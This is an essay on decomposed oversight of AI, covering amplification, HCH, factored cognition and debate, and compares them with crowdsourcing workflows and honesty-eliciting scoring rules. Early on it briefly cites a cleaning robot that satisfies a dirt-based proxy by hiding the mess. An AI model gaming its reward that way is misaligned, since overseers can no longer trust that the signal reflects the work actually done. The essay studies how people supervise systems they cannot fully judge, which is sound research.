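# Crowdsourcing, Peer Prediction and Mechanism Design as Precursors of Decomposed Oversight

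## What decomposed oversight is, and how to tell borrowing from rediscovery

Decomposed oversight is a way of supervising an AI system whose work is too hard for its supervisor to judge as a whole. The supervisor splits the judging into smaller judgments that someone who knows less than the system can make, then combines them into an overall verdict. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed several versions since 2016. But people had to reward or reject work they could not evaluate long before AI. A firm where nobody reads Finnish still has to accept or reject the translation of a Finnish page it paid an anonymous online worker to produce. A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell has to believe one of them.

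*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk by the non-profit research group Ought, gives the example of someone with glasses who is considering laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because over ten years it will save more money and time than it takes. If both experts care only about the fee or score they get for their answer, the patient has no good way to choose between them. The patient is the judge here, meaning the person or model who decides while knowing less than those who supply the answers. But the patient can check smaller questions. If one expert says the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss appearance, cost and complications, and another says they discuss fraud and cancer, the patient can read the posts and reward the better report. A few such checked answers help the patient judge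 the harder question of which factors matter, and that helps with the original question. Ought calls this factored evaluation. It works only if the answer to each smaller question is a good guide to the larger one. A list of factors may accurately reflect ten Reddit posts and still leave out the factor that should decide the matter.

The patient lacks ground truth, which is a correct answer from an outside source that can be used to check a report. Some reading is enough to find one for the question about Reddit, but none is available for the question about surgery on the day the patient must choose.

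Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided, and the name also covers the methods proposed for solving it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) treats it as a shortage of time. The owner of a cleaning robot could judge its work well after a few hours of inspection, but cannot spend those hours on every training example. Training therefore relies on easily checked signs such as visible dirt, which a robot can satisfy by hiding the mess. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) focuses instead on competence, because the AI may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The difference matters when looking for precedents, since more money would solve the robot owner's problem but not that of a supervisor less skilled than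 the AI.

Without ground truth, nobody could tell whether the judge got it right, so experimenters test these methods on questions with known answers and hide the answers from the judge. Ought asked judges about a Wikipedia article they had never read. Bowman and colleagues gave people an unreliable chatbot to consult and asked them exam questions outside their knowledge and questions about long stories they had too little time to read. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points above the chatbot alone and up to 36 above their own unaided results. The samples were small, with 100 questions for each task and four people whose answers counted. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person in each group who did too well alone to count as a weak judge.

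### Amplification, HCH, factored cognition and debate

Amplification trains a model on the answers that a person gives when copies of the same model help with subquestions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, meant it for tasks such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where evidence about the outcome takes ten years to arrive. The person asks copies of the model to compare the designs for cost, usefulness and risk, weighs the replies and gives an answer. The model then learns to produce that answer directly, which makes it a better helper in the next round. In one test problem, the model must work out where a given item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated 16 times. Someone who can look up the result of one shuffle can work out the result of two. Once the model has learned to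 answer for two shuffles, asking it twice in a row gives the answer for four, and later rounds reach 8 and 16, though nobody ever supplies the correct answer for 16. In these experiments a hand-written program split up the tasks in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the imagined end point of that climb. A man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a Hugh who consults a Hugh, without end. Nobody can build this, but it defines what one would want from a system, namely the considered judgment of a person who has as much help as the question needs. Even a truncated version is enormous. If every Hugh asks three subquestions, the tenth level down has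 59,049 Hughs. If all goes well, amplification produces a single model that approximates such a team.

Both ideas depend on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small and mostly independent tasks, which also gives its name to the research programme built on it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* argues that a supervisor can inspect each step of a procedure that people laid out and understand, whereas a system trained end to end offers only its final result. The independence of the tasks is doubtful, because a helper who sees one subquestion may be unable to notice that the main question was badly put. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces separately can be far less efficient than considering a problem whole, but they reply that this doesn't matter because the splitting serves only to produce training data. If ten copies of the model together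 do 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from their work.

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge in a zero-sum game, and each is rewarded for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they leave for experiments to test. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats debate as closely related to factored cognition and amplification, because the debaters narrow their dispute until they reach something the judge can verify. According to Christiano and colleagues, debate differs from amplification mainly in that a debater with a stake in the main question answers the subquestions, rather than an independent copy with no side to defend.

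These methods are still some way from practical use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against other ways of supervising agents in production. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

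### Paying for honest reports

Christiano and colleagues could leave motives aside because every copy of their model learns only to solve the problem it is given. They count freedom from "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences" as an advantage over human teams. Online workers and hired experts do have motives, and economists design mechanisms to address them. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction, that turns people's reports or actions into payments or decisions.

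An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone. A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting is an equilibrium, though some writers reserve the term for the stronger case in which honesty is the best choice whatever the others do. Under the weaker definition, the mechanism can also have equilibria in which participants don't report honestly. Suppose a website pays two reviewers a dollar each whenever they label a photograph the same way, as offensive or harmless. Honesty may well be the best reply for a reviewer who expects the other to look and answer honestly. But if each expects the other to label everything harmless, neither gains by looking at all. In this uninformative equilibrium, the website pays both reviewers in full for reports that carry no information.

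Honesty is easier to buy when the truth will come out later. A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability forecasts that is highest in expectation when forecasters state their real belief. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952. Take a surgeon who privately gives a patient a 70 per cent chance of needing no glasses a year after the operation. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that then happened. If the surgeon reports a probability *p* of success, the expected score is

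0.7 ln *p* + 0.3 ln(1 − *p*).

An honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of −0.61. Reporting 0.9 to sound confident lowers it to −0.76, because the surgeon scores a little better if the operation succeeds but gets −2.30 instead of −1.20 if it fails. Reporting a cautious 0.5 gives −0.69. Setting the derivative of the expected score, 0.7/*p* − 0.3/(1 − *p*), equal to zero gives *p* = 0.7, and the same algebra shows that the best report is always the forecaster's real belief. The scores are all negative, but adding a flat fee makes up for that without changing the incentive.

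A rule can look reasonable and still fail this test. One such rule pays a surgeon *p* if the operation succeeds and 1 − *p* if it does not, where *p* is the probability of success the surgeon reports. A surgeon who is 70 per cent sure of success has an expected payment of 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is largest at *p* = 1, and so does best to claim certainty.

Forecasting tournaments apply proper scoring rules to large crowds. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the website Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Neither score can be computed until the outcome is known. Partial information about the right answer sometimes helps. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy largely from labels that rule out one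 wrong answer without identifying the right one. But scoring rules can't be applied if nothing about the answer is ever revealed.

### Three questions for a judge

A judge in this position may ask how to split the work, how to reward honesty when the correct answer is unknown, or how to set opponents against each other. Each question has its own older literature.

Crowdsourcing is the practice of giving tasks to many people online. Researchers in the field designed workflows, which are fixed procedures for splitting a task, assigning the pieces and recombining the results. Factored cognition is the closest counterpart to these workflows in alignment.

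Researchers in mechanism design came to study how to reward honesty when the correct answer is unknown. Under the Bayesian truth serum, people give an answer and forecast others' answers, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Peer prediction mechanisms reward each report by how well it predicts or matches the reports of others. The website with two reviewers is a crude example, and better designs have to deal with the same uninformative equilibrium.

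Courts have long used adversarial procedure, in which the opposing parties lead the fact-finding and argue before a judge. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge leads the fact-finding instead. Economists have modeled competing advocates, and their models are relevant to choosing between the two procedures. Debate is the oversight method that most obviously resembles adversarial procedure.

The questions are easier to separate than the methods, because one method can address more than one of them. Debate narrows a question and also has opponents argue over it. Factored evaluation splits the question and also pays untrusted experts according to the verdict, and Ought describes the task as a "mechanism design problem". An old method and a new one can therefore match on one question and differ on another. Amplification, for example, divides labour much as a crowd workflow does, but its helpers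 have no wages at stake.

### Evidence of borrowing and of rediscovery

Such likenesses do not by themselves show that one idea descended from another. In a passage of *Verbal Behavior* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2025) reproduces, the psychologist B. F. Skinner set two conditions for calling part of a literary work borrowed. One must find a similar passage that the author could have read, and show that the author was unlikely to have written the same thing for other reasons. The second condition is very hard to meet for ideas as general as dividing a task or hearing the other side. Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, concludes that proving intellectual influence is practically impossible, so the historian can only weigh evidence.

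Independent discovery is common enough to be a serious alternative explanation to borrowing. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points to a list of nearly 150 cases that Ogburn and Thomas compiled in 1922, and to examples such as the nearly simultaneous telephone patent applications by Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton held that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so the ones made only once need special explanation. One of his cases was Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until others rediscovered them. Merton (1963) also remarked that scholars kept rediscovering the fact that multiple discoveries occur. The list doesn't show how often independent discovery happens, and it falls well short of establishing Merton's general claim, but it is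 enough to make resemblance weak evidence of borrowing.

Two fields may also share an idea because both took it from a third. Irving and colleagues state their hopes for debate in terms of Nash equilibria, and designers of payment rules also reason about equilibria, but both could have learned the concept from any game theory textbook. Shared vocabulary is similarly weak evidence of borrowing. Ought's references to mechanism design suggest familiarity with the field but don't connect factored evaluation to any particular mechanism in it.

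A citation is better evidence, especially where an author introduces the method in question. A citation in a survey of related work may have been added after the idea was complete. An acknowledged debt is stronger evidence still. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges in a footnote that its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system sees its reward only part of the time, "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of its authors. The footnote establishes where the passage came from and shows that a search confined to journals would miss some of what alignment writers used. If an author worked in both fields, that is good evidence that they knew the older ideas but weaker evidence that they used them, since people often know a method and choose not to use it.

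The evidence for rediscovery is an author's account of a different origin, or a statement that the author did not know the earlier work. Irving and colleagues, for instance, introduce debate through complexity theory and programs that learn Go by playing against themselves, which points to an origin in computer science. Such accounts can be unreliable, because authors present an idea in a persuasive order, which may not be the order in which they developed it, and few people remember all their sources. A remark made at the time, before anyone had raised a question of credit, is more trustworthy than a later one.

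A missing citation is weak evidence that an author didn't know the earlier work. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) examined the content of biogeography articles and found that most of the influences on them went uncited, and that they made extensive use of work that is rarely cited. The proportions may differ in machine learning, but an alignment paper that doesn't cite peer prediction could still come from someone who had never heard of it or from someone who knew it well and thought it irrelevant. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from the author's other writings, career or statements.

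## How researchers split complex tasks among online crowds

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people, called requesters, post small tasks and pay strangers a few cents each to do them. Workers, nicknamed Turkers, choose tasks from a public list. Typical jobs in 2010 were labeling photographs, judging whether search results were relevant and transcribing recordings. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 13,449 listings that February and found that the most common price was three cents. *The Future of Crowd Work*, by Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, cites reports that workers earned about two dollars an hour on average.

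Almost all of this work consisted of simple tasks that did not depend on one another. A requester with a thousand photographs could post them all at once, ask three people to label each, and keep the most common label. Requesters needed this check because they knew little about the workers' skills, could not watch them work, and had few ways to punish cheats, who could simply leave. Majority voting doesn't work for writing an article, because no two people write the same paragraph. The sections also depend on an outline, which somebody has to settle first. One business, CastingWords, had managed a more complicated job. It cut recordings into overlapping segments, paid some workers to transcribe them and others to check the transcripts, and joined the results automatically. But recordings can be divided by time, and there is no equally obvious way to divide an essay.

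Paying by the piece is much older than the internet. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*, by Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, begins with the 19th-century astronomer George Airy, who broke the calculation of star tables into sums that young men with basic mathematics could do by post. Two of them did each calculation and another person compared the answers. Piecework spread through farming, clothing and the railways, and it peaked in engineering during the Second World War, when factories trained women quickly for single tasks. Piece rates covered 60 per cent of metalworkers in 1942 and 8 per cent in 1961. One explanation for the collapse is that employers could not easily evaluate work with several dimensions of quality. When output is easier to count than to judge, piece rates encourage workers to produce more work of lower quality.

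### Finding, fixing and checking

Soylent is an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends a writer's text to Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) estimated that roughly 30 per cent of workers' output on such open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as they could. One was given an error-filled paragraph from a school essay about *Of Mice and Men* and corrected a single character. Others did too much. One who was asked only to reword a phrase replaced "dominant" with ten near-synonyms and left the sentence ungrammatical. Well-meaning proofreaders also added mistakes, such as shortening the novel's title to *Of Mice* or calling it a movie.

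Bernstein and colleagues responded with a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify, which the same school essay can illustrate. The essay contains the words "for a theme to be pervasive is must be present" and ends with "this theme is pursuit of dreams". In the Find stage, about ten workers read the paragraph and each marks at least one phrase that needs attention. Suppose five of them mark "is must be", three mark "is pursuit of dreams" and one objects to the title of the novel. Soylent keeps any passage that at least a fifth of the workers marked, so it passes on the two real mistakes and drops the objection to the title.

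In the Fix stage, three to five workers receive one of these passages. They can read the whole paragraph but can edit only the text around the marked words. Three of them might write "it must be", one "is must have been", and another several alternatives. In the Verify stage, three to five workers see the different versions in random order and vote for the best. Soylent bars workers from voting on passages they helped fix. When the writer wants to shorten the text rather than correct it, the voters instead flag versions that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, and the software keeps the rest.

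A worker who both found and fixed mistakes could fix the easiest one and stop, but a worker assigned a specific mistake, such as "is pursuit of dreams", has no easier one to choose. Separating the stages also lets the software identify which edits are alternative fixes for the same problem, which would be hard if every worker returned a rewritten paragraph. Bernstein and colleagues also believed from experience that workers are better at vetting suggestions than at producing them, and the separate vote makes use of this.

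Their trials give that belief only partial support. In the proofreading trial, 28 of the 62 corrections that workers proposed were ungrammatical, but the voters' choices repaired 29 of the 33 errors the crowd had found. The voters did much worse in the shortening trial, where 37 of the 126 suggested cuts and rewrites were ungrammatical. They caught 19 of those but also rejected 15 suggestions that were fine, so they were wrong about 26 per cent of the suggestions, hardly better than the 29 per cent error rate of the people they were checking. This difference may be due to the form of the question, since proofreading voters had to pick one good version out of several, whereas shortening voters had to decide which versions were bad. If so, checking work is easier than doing it only when the checker is asked the right kind of question.

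When Soylent was tested as a proofreader on five texts with 49 errors, its crowd found 67 per cent of them and Word's own checker found 30 per cent. Together they found 82 per cent, because they tended to catch different errors. The crowd also cut texts to between 78 and 90 per cent of their length in one pass. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average, of which 55 cents paid for finding passages, 48 for rewriting them and 38 for checking. The work took about two minutes, but the writer typically waited another 18 for workers to turn up. Proofreading cost more, at $3.40 a paragraph, partly because Bernstein and colleagues had chosen paragraphs with many errors.

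### Improving and voting in turn

Soylent sent its requests to workers through TurKit, a toolkit for writing programs that call on people as ordinary programs call subroutines. Because human answers are slow and cost money, TurKit saves each one as it arrives. If the program crashes, it restarts from the beginning and reuses the saved answers.

In *TurKit*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) used their toolkit mainly to run loops in which one worker writes a paragraph and the next tries to improve it. Other workers then vote on whether the old or new version is better, and the winning version goes to the next writer. To save money, a program can buy three votes and pay for more only if they disagree.

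In one run, workers took turns describing a photograph of lightning, and voters chose between each new version and the current one. The first worker wrote a single line about a strike near a tree and a building. The second added the silhouettes and won four of five votes, and the third added some white clouds and won all five. The fourth replaced most of this detail with praise for a "wonderful capture of the nature". Only one of five voters preferred that version, so the program discarded it and the fifth worker started from the third version. By the sixth round, the description covered the rooftops, the dark blue sky and the many arms of the lightning.

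That is an easy task for a judge, but judges can be swayed by the wrong things. Little and colleagues noticed that most improvements in such experiments made the paragraph longer, up to a limit of 500 characters. A longer description of a photograph may well be better, but the pattern doesn't show how much voters were rewarding accuracy rather than length.

The loops were cheap. Across 20 experiments, TurKit programs paid workers $364.85 for 29,731 pieces of work, a little over a cent each. A one-cent task took about four minutes from posting to first completion. Workers in a loop could also do things that one worker alone probably could not. In another experiment, workers had to transcribe a passage that Little and colleagues had blurred until it was barely legible. After four rounds the transcription was mostly gaps, but each recovered word made its neighbours easier to guess, and after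 twelve rounds only one word was wrong.

A wrong guess can spread in the same way, and Little and colleagues saw early mistakes mislead later workers. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues compared chains, in which workers build on earlier answers, with people working separately on the same task. Chains raised average quality in writing, brainstorming and transcription, though the gain in transcription was not statistically significant. But Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, found that building on earlier answers reduced variety and could leave a chain stuck. Someone who needs a single excellent idea may therefore do better with many separate attempts, even if their average quality is lower.

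### Partition, map and reduce

A loop improves one object that is small enough for every worker to read. CrowdForge, a system the Carnegie Mellon researchers described in 2011, was meant for larger jobs. Its terms come from MapReduce, a way of spreading a computation over many machines. In a partition step, a worker divides the job into parts. In a map step, other workers each process one part, and in a reduce step someone merges their results.

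CrowdForge split the writing of an encyclopedia article among workers on Mechanical Turk. One worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History" and "Geography". For each heading, several workers each submitted one fact with a link to its source, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. The software then placed the paragraphs one after another. CrowdForge's designers had first considered asking one person to research and write each section, but judged that this was more than a Mechanical Turk worker would take on. They did not have to know the headings in advance, because the software generated the later tasks from the worker's outline.

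They tested the system by having a crowd write five articles about New York City. Each article took an average of 36 small tasks and cost $3.26. For comparison, eight workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05. The crowd's articles averaged 658 words and the individuals' 393. Fifteen new workers then rated each article on a five-point scale for use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure, and how much they liked it. The crowd's articles scored 4.01 on average, the individuals' 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia article on New York 3.95. The crowd's articles also varied less in quality than the individuals'.

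The crowd's win is surprising, since no worker saw the whole job, but the margin was a quarter of a point across 13 articles, right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). The raters were also Mechanical Turk workers, who had no special knowledge of New York and were not told to check the facts. The experiment shows that divided work can please a casual reader at the same price, but it is much weaker evidence that the articles were accurate.

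Other jobs did not get done unless they were divided. CrowdForge produced a table comparing cars for a suburban family. One worker listed criteria, another listed cars, and others found facts for each cell and condensed them into a sentence. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The researchers also offered individual workers more than they had paid the whole group to produce such a table alone, but none did.

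The hardest test was turning a research paper from the journal *Science*, about how social influence makes songs popular, into a news story. The designers worked with two professional journalists to build a procedure of 31 subtasks, which used 262 worker judgments and cost about $100. Workers could not handle reading the paper and naming its most important finding, so the designers gave them the abstract and an example of a good opening. Four expert raters, including a journalist and the paper's lead author, gave the 16 resulting openings scores from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7. The descriptions of the research did worse, with none scoring above 4.4. No worker mentioned one of the paper's main findings, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The lead author said many real reporters had missed it too.

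### Letting workers decide how to split the task

Soylent's workers could not change the stages of their workflow, and CrowdForge's workers could choose the headings but not what happened to them. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann gave workers more control in Turkomatic, which they described in 2011 and 2012. A requester types in a job in ordinary language, and workers decide whether it is simple enough to do. If it isn't, they break it into smaller jobs, which go back to the market for other workers to do or break up. Others then combine the finished pieces. The crowd creates the workflow as it works, rather than following one designed beforehand.

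The crowd was only partly successful when it planned without supervision. Turkomatic also shows the requester the growing plan as a diagram, and lets them rewrite a badly stated subtask or ask for a new solution. Kulkarni and colleagues found that intervening in this way substantially improved the results. This option is more useful to requesters who can recognize a sensible plan than to those who delegate the planning because they cannot do it themselves.

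Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2011), in *Crowdsourcing General Computation*, treated the same choice as a general principle. They argued that people could not only supply answers at the end points of a program but also control it, by deciding when to split a problem, when to solve it and when to go back and try something else. One of their examples was sorting. The Quicksort algorithm picks an item from near the middle of a list, divides the rest into items above and below it, and repeats the process on each part. In a system called TurkSort, workers could pick the middle item, divide a list or simply put it in order. A computer needs a rule for when to stop dividing, but in TurkSort the dividing stopped wherever a worker decided to sort a list instead.

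An algorithm that works well on a computer may not suit a crowd. Zhang and colleagues suggested that Quicksort could fail on a list of restaurants because people find it hard to name a middling restaurant. They proposed measuring how well workers do each kind of step, then choosing an algorithm to suit them.

In one open-ended problem, researchers asked workers how to help a loved one with Lou Gehrig's disease. Each worker saw the list so far, added one step and explained why it would help. Some steps, such as reading the memoir *Tuesdays with Morrie*, were specific enough to act on, but "Research the disease" was not. The researchers planned to have workers label such steps and divide them again, perhaps into finding trustworthy articles and summarising them. Workers might also combine the solutions, and could divide that task too if it proved too hard.

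This design comes closest to the recursion in HCH. Like Hugh, the worker receives a question and may either answer it or pass parts of it to others who have the same choice. Ought later ran similar experiments with people. But Zhang and colleagues were setting out a research agenda. They showed a mostly correct ordering of tiles by shade and a list of suggestions about Lou Gehrig's disease, but gave no success rates. Turkomatic's mixed results are better evidence of how crowds perform when they plan their own work.

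### Errors, lost context and dependent pieces

Kittur and colleagues described crowd workflows as "still quite brittle" and most successful on narrow tasks. They are brittle partly because mistakes grow as they pass from worker to worker. In the New York experiment, only one worker wrote each outline and nobody checked it, so a single bad outline damaged everything based on it.

Adding workers at the vulnerable step can reduce this risk. CrowdForge's designers asked 20 workers to outline an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, then asked 20 others to combine the best parts of three of those outlines each. When new workers compared merged outlines with originals, they preferred the merged ones 61 per cent of the time. Seven of the original outlines won 35 per cent or less of their comparisons, while every merged outline won more than that. Merging improved the best results as well as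 the worst, which a vote among the existing outlines could not have done. Checks that rely on agreement have another weakness. One Turker told Kittur and colleagues that "people collude to agree on wrong answers to trick the system." Some payment rules try to deal with this.

Workers also make mistakes because they lack context. Soylent's proofreaders left "GUI" in the singular where the author meant "GUIs", because they did not know that it stood for "graphical user interface". According to Alkhatib and colleagues, researchers had generally found that smaller tasks limit the damage one bad worker can do but deprive workers of the context they need to do well. For instance, when different people edit neighbouring paragraphs, their edits are inconsistent.

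Giving workers context also takes up their time. Zhang and colleagues point out that if understanding a project takes longer than a worker is willing to spend on it, collaboration becomes wasteful or impossible. They studied the problem with the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small board until they are in order. Each worker made only one move, and without guidance successive workers could keep returning to the same positions. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed each worker the previous move and a short explanation of it. One worker spotted a promising series of moves and described it to the next, which saved many steps. A few words from one person were enough in that case, but the whole state of an 8-puzzle is visible on a small board, unlike the state of a half-written article.

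Dependence between the pieces is harder to fix. When Soylent shortened a technical text, one group of workers cut a phrase and another cut the parenthesis that went with it. Each cut made sense alone, but the two did not match. Showing the workers more of the original text would not have helped, because they could already read the whole paragraph. They needed to know what others were cutting at the same time. CrowdForge acknowledges the same weakness in its fact-gathering, where several workers could submit the same fact. It suggests that showing workers each other's answers might help, but would also take up their time and might lead them to copy one another.

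Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine made the most general criticism in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). They followed 22 workers in six online teams, each with a workflow for a web development project. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan when the work showed that it needed changing. Drawing on earlier research about organisations, Retelny and colleagues argued that every sufficiently complex goal calls for open-ended adaptation. If so, no fixed workflow will be enough, however well designed, because its designer would have to foresee what people only learn by doing the work.

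The study covered only six teams, and because all of them used workflows, it could not measure how much better they would have done without one. Its argument does fit the earlier failures. Alkhatib and colleagues, who also include Bernstein, reached a similar view from the history of piecework. The efficiency experts who set piece rates for railway workshops could time a familiar operation, but they could not have done so for scientific research, where nobody knows how many attempts a step will take. Alkhatib and colleagues also cite logo design, which requires a deep understanding of the client that a small task cannot convey.

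One reply is to have software adapt the workflow, as in CLOWDER, a system designed by Weld, Mausam and Dai, computer scientists at the University of Washington. It learns how reliable each worker is and how difficult each task is, and manages the work accordingly. Such a system could reasonably collect more votes on a hard question, but it is less clear how it would detect that the project was built around the wrong question.

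Another response is to give people the authority to change the plan. Also in 2017, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues built "flash organizations". They hired online workers with professional skills into roles, teams and a hierarchy, and let them reorganise the work as it progressed. These groups completed projects in product design, software and game production that microtask workflows had not been able to handle. However, the approach lost much of the appeal of microtasks, since the requester now needed skilled workers and leaders who understood the project.

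Kittur and colleagues had already proposed hierarchies in which someone might be a worker on one job and a manager on the next, along with ways for workers to halt a procedure that was going wrong. Researchers did overcome some practical obstacles. In his introduction to Bernstein, Little and colleagues' *Soylent* (2015), a later version of the original paper, Kittur reported that methods such as paying workers to stay on call had cut recruitment time from minutes to seconds. Not all workers wanted managers, however. One respondent to the survey for *The Future of Crowd Work* said "Anyone can be their own boss" and counted the absence of a hierarchy among the most satisfying things about Mechanical Turk.

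## Factored cognition compared with crowd workflows

To introduce factored cognition, Ought asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 assistants to help. Each assistant also has 15 minutes and, in later rounds, another 100 assistants. The arrangement resembles posting jobs on Mechanical Turk, except that the assistants are copies of the person who asks. They are "just as capable and motivated", and they work so fast that their answers seem to arrive immediately. The thought experiment therefore leaves out the careless work and long waits that Soylent's designers had to plan for.

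Using copies of one person, however, removes the benefit of voting. When three strangers label the same photograph, their mistakes are at least partly independent, so a vote catches some of them. In HCH, three copies of Hugh who receive the same question give the same answer, even when it is wrong. HCH would need some other check, such as working out the answer a second way.

In factored cognition, whoever receives a question decides how to split it, at every level of the tree. This differs from Soylent and CrowdForge, but Turkomatic and the design that Zhang and colleagues proposed for open-ended problems take the same approach.

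Workers in both traditions often see only part of the job, though for different reasons. CrowdForge kept tasks small so that workers would accept them. Ought wants "small and mostly context-free contributions" because a model needs examples of thinking to imitate, and the only concrete way Ought knows to supply them is to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. A helper who understood the whole project would therefore spoil one of Ought's experiments, though the same person would be welcome on Mechanical Turk.

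The biggest difference is that a requester who pays for an article about New York wants to use it, whereas amplification needs the answer only as training data and can tolerate waste that a requester could not afford. Christiano and colleagues add that the helpers can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a job is hard to do in parallel. But amplification needs a far wider range of subquestions than a workflow like CrowdForge, which needed only the subtasks for the article it was producing. The model has to practise on every kind of subquestion that might come up on the way to an answer, and for realistic tasks somebody would have to assemble those questions.

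### Three pictures of HCH

William Saunders, who had begun working with Ought as a student, argued in 2019 that people who picture HCH as a kind of Mechanical Turk have an incomplete argument for its safety. He described three ways to picture the person inside the process.

In the Mechanical Turk picture, an online worker named Bob reads a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and turns their replies into an answer. The case for safety is that Bob means well, reasons with human concepts, and has to write to the others in ordinary language that someone can monitor.

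In the Lookup Table picture, a safety researcher called Alice leads a team that writes down 100 million possible questions. For each one, the team lists the subquestions to ask and writes simple code to combine the answers. The "human" in HCH is then a search through this table, not a person like Bob. No one's good intentions guide the system as it runs, so trust has to come from what Alice's team knows about safety, what it can prove about the table and how the system performs in demonstrations.

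The Overseer's Manual combines the two. Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions. Bob studies and follows it, and the team checks his work. Saunders compares Bob to a translator. A table of German translations for every possible ten-word English sentence would be too big to write down, but a trained person can supply any entry on demand. Bob likewise replaces a table that would be too big to write down. The case for safety again rests on the team's preparation, which includes working out how Bob will behave once he has read the manual.

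Saunders thought the first picture left out this preparation. As the tree grows, well-meaning Bobs might hand control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe procedure that none of them had examined. A team that designs the splitting can at least look for such dangers beforehand. One objection is that HCH appealed to some people precisely because it didn't require researchers to foresee every serious problem. Saunders partly conceded this. He replied that someone with a manual, unlike a table, can still notice a typing error in a question and answer it sensibly. But he added that people who see very little text have little chance to notice anything.

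The name "Mechanical Turk" fits the first picture only loosely. Most workflows that researchers ran on the site, including Soylent and CrowdForge, were closer to the manual, because their designers planned the stages in advance. Bob's counterparts are the workers in Turkomatic. Saunders's contrast therefore distinguishes some crowd workflows from others and doesn't separate crowdsourcing as a whole from HCH.

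The crowd evidence gives him some support, since Turkomatic did better when requesters corrected the workers' plans. But that evidence is about competence. Bad plans produced poor work, and nobody tested whether a large group of well-meaning workers could lead one another into something dangerous. Correcting plans by hand would also be impractical in a tree as large as HCH's.

### Splitting by program and splitting by people

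*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* used five puzzles in its experiments, including the repeated shuffle. In another, a table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and the model must add up the values of all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*. Each star can be either digit, so sixteen strings match this pattern. The hand-written program makes two subquestions by replacing the first star with 0 in one and 1 in the other, then adds the two answers. Once no stars are left, the answer is a single entry in the table. The other three puzzles involved chains of definitions, tree-shaped diagrams and the shortest route through a network.

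Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. This is encouraging if people are to provide the demonstrations, though Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more. Errors built up with depth. A model with helpers needed several of their answers to be right at once, so it was slightly less accurate than the helpers were on the easier questions one level down.

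Ought tested whether people could do the splitting that Christiano and colleagues had left to a program. Its experiments involved no machine learning.

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, a web application for recursive question-answering. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or write subquestions for others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the group finished only a few.

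Ought blamed the shortage of time for most of the unfinished questions. It also came to think that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much text they could read and write would work better. It thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It confidently predicted that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but warned that the sessions had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

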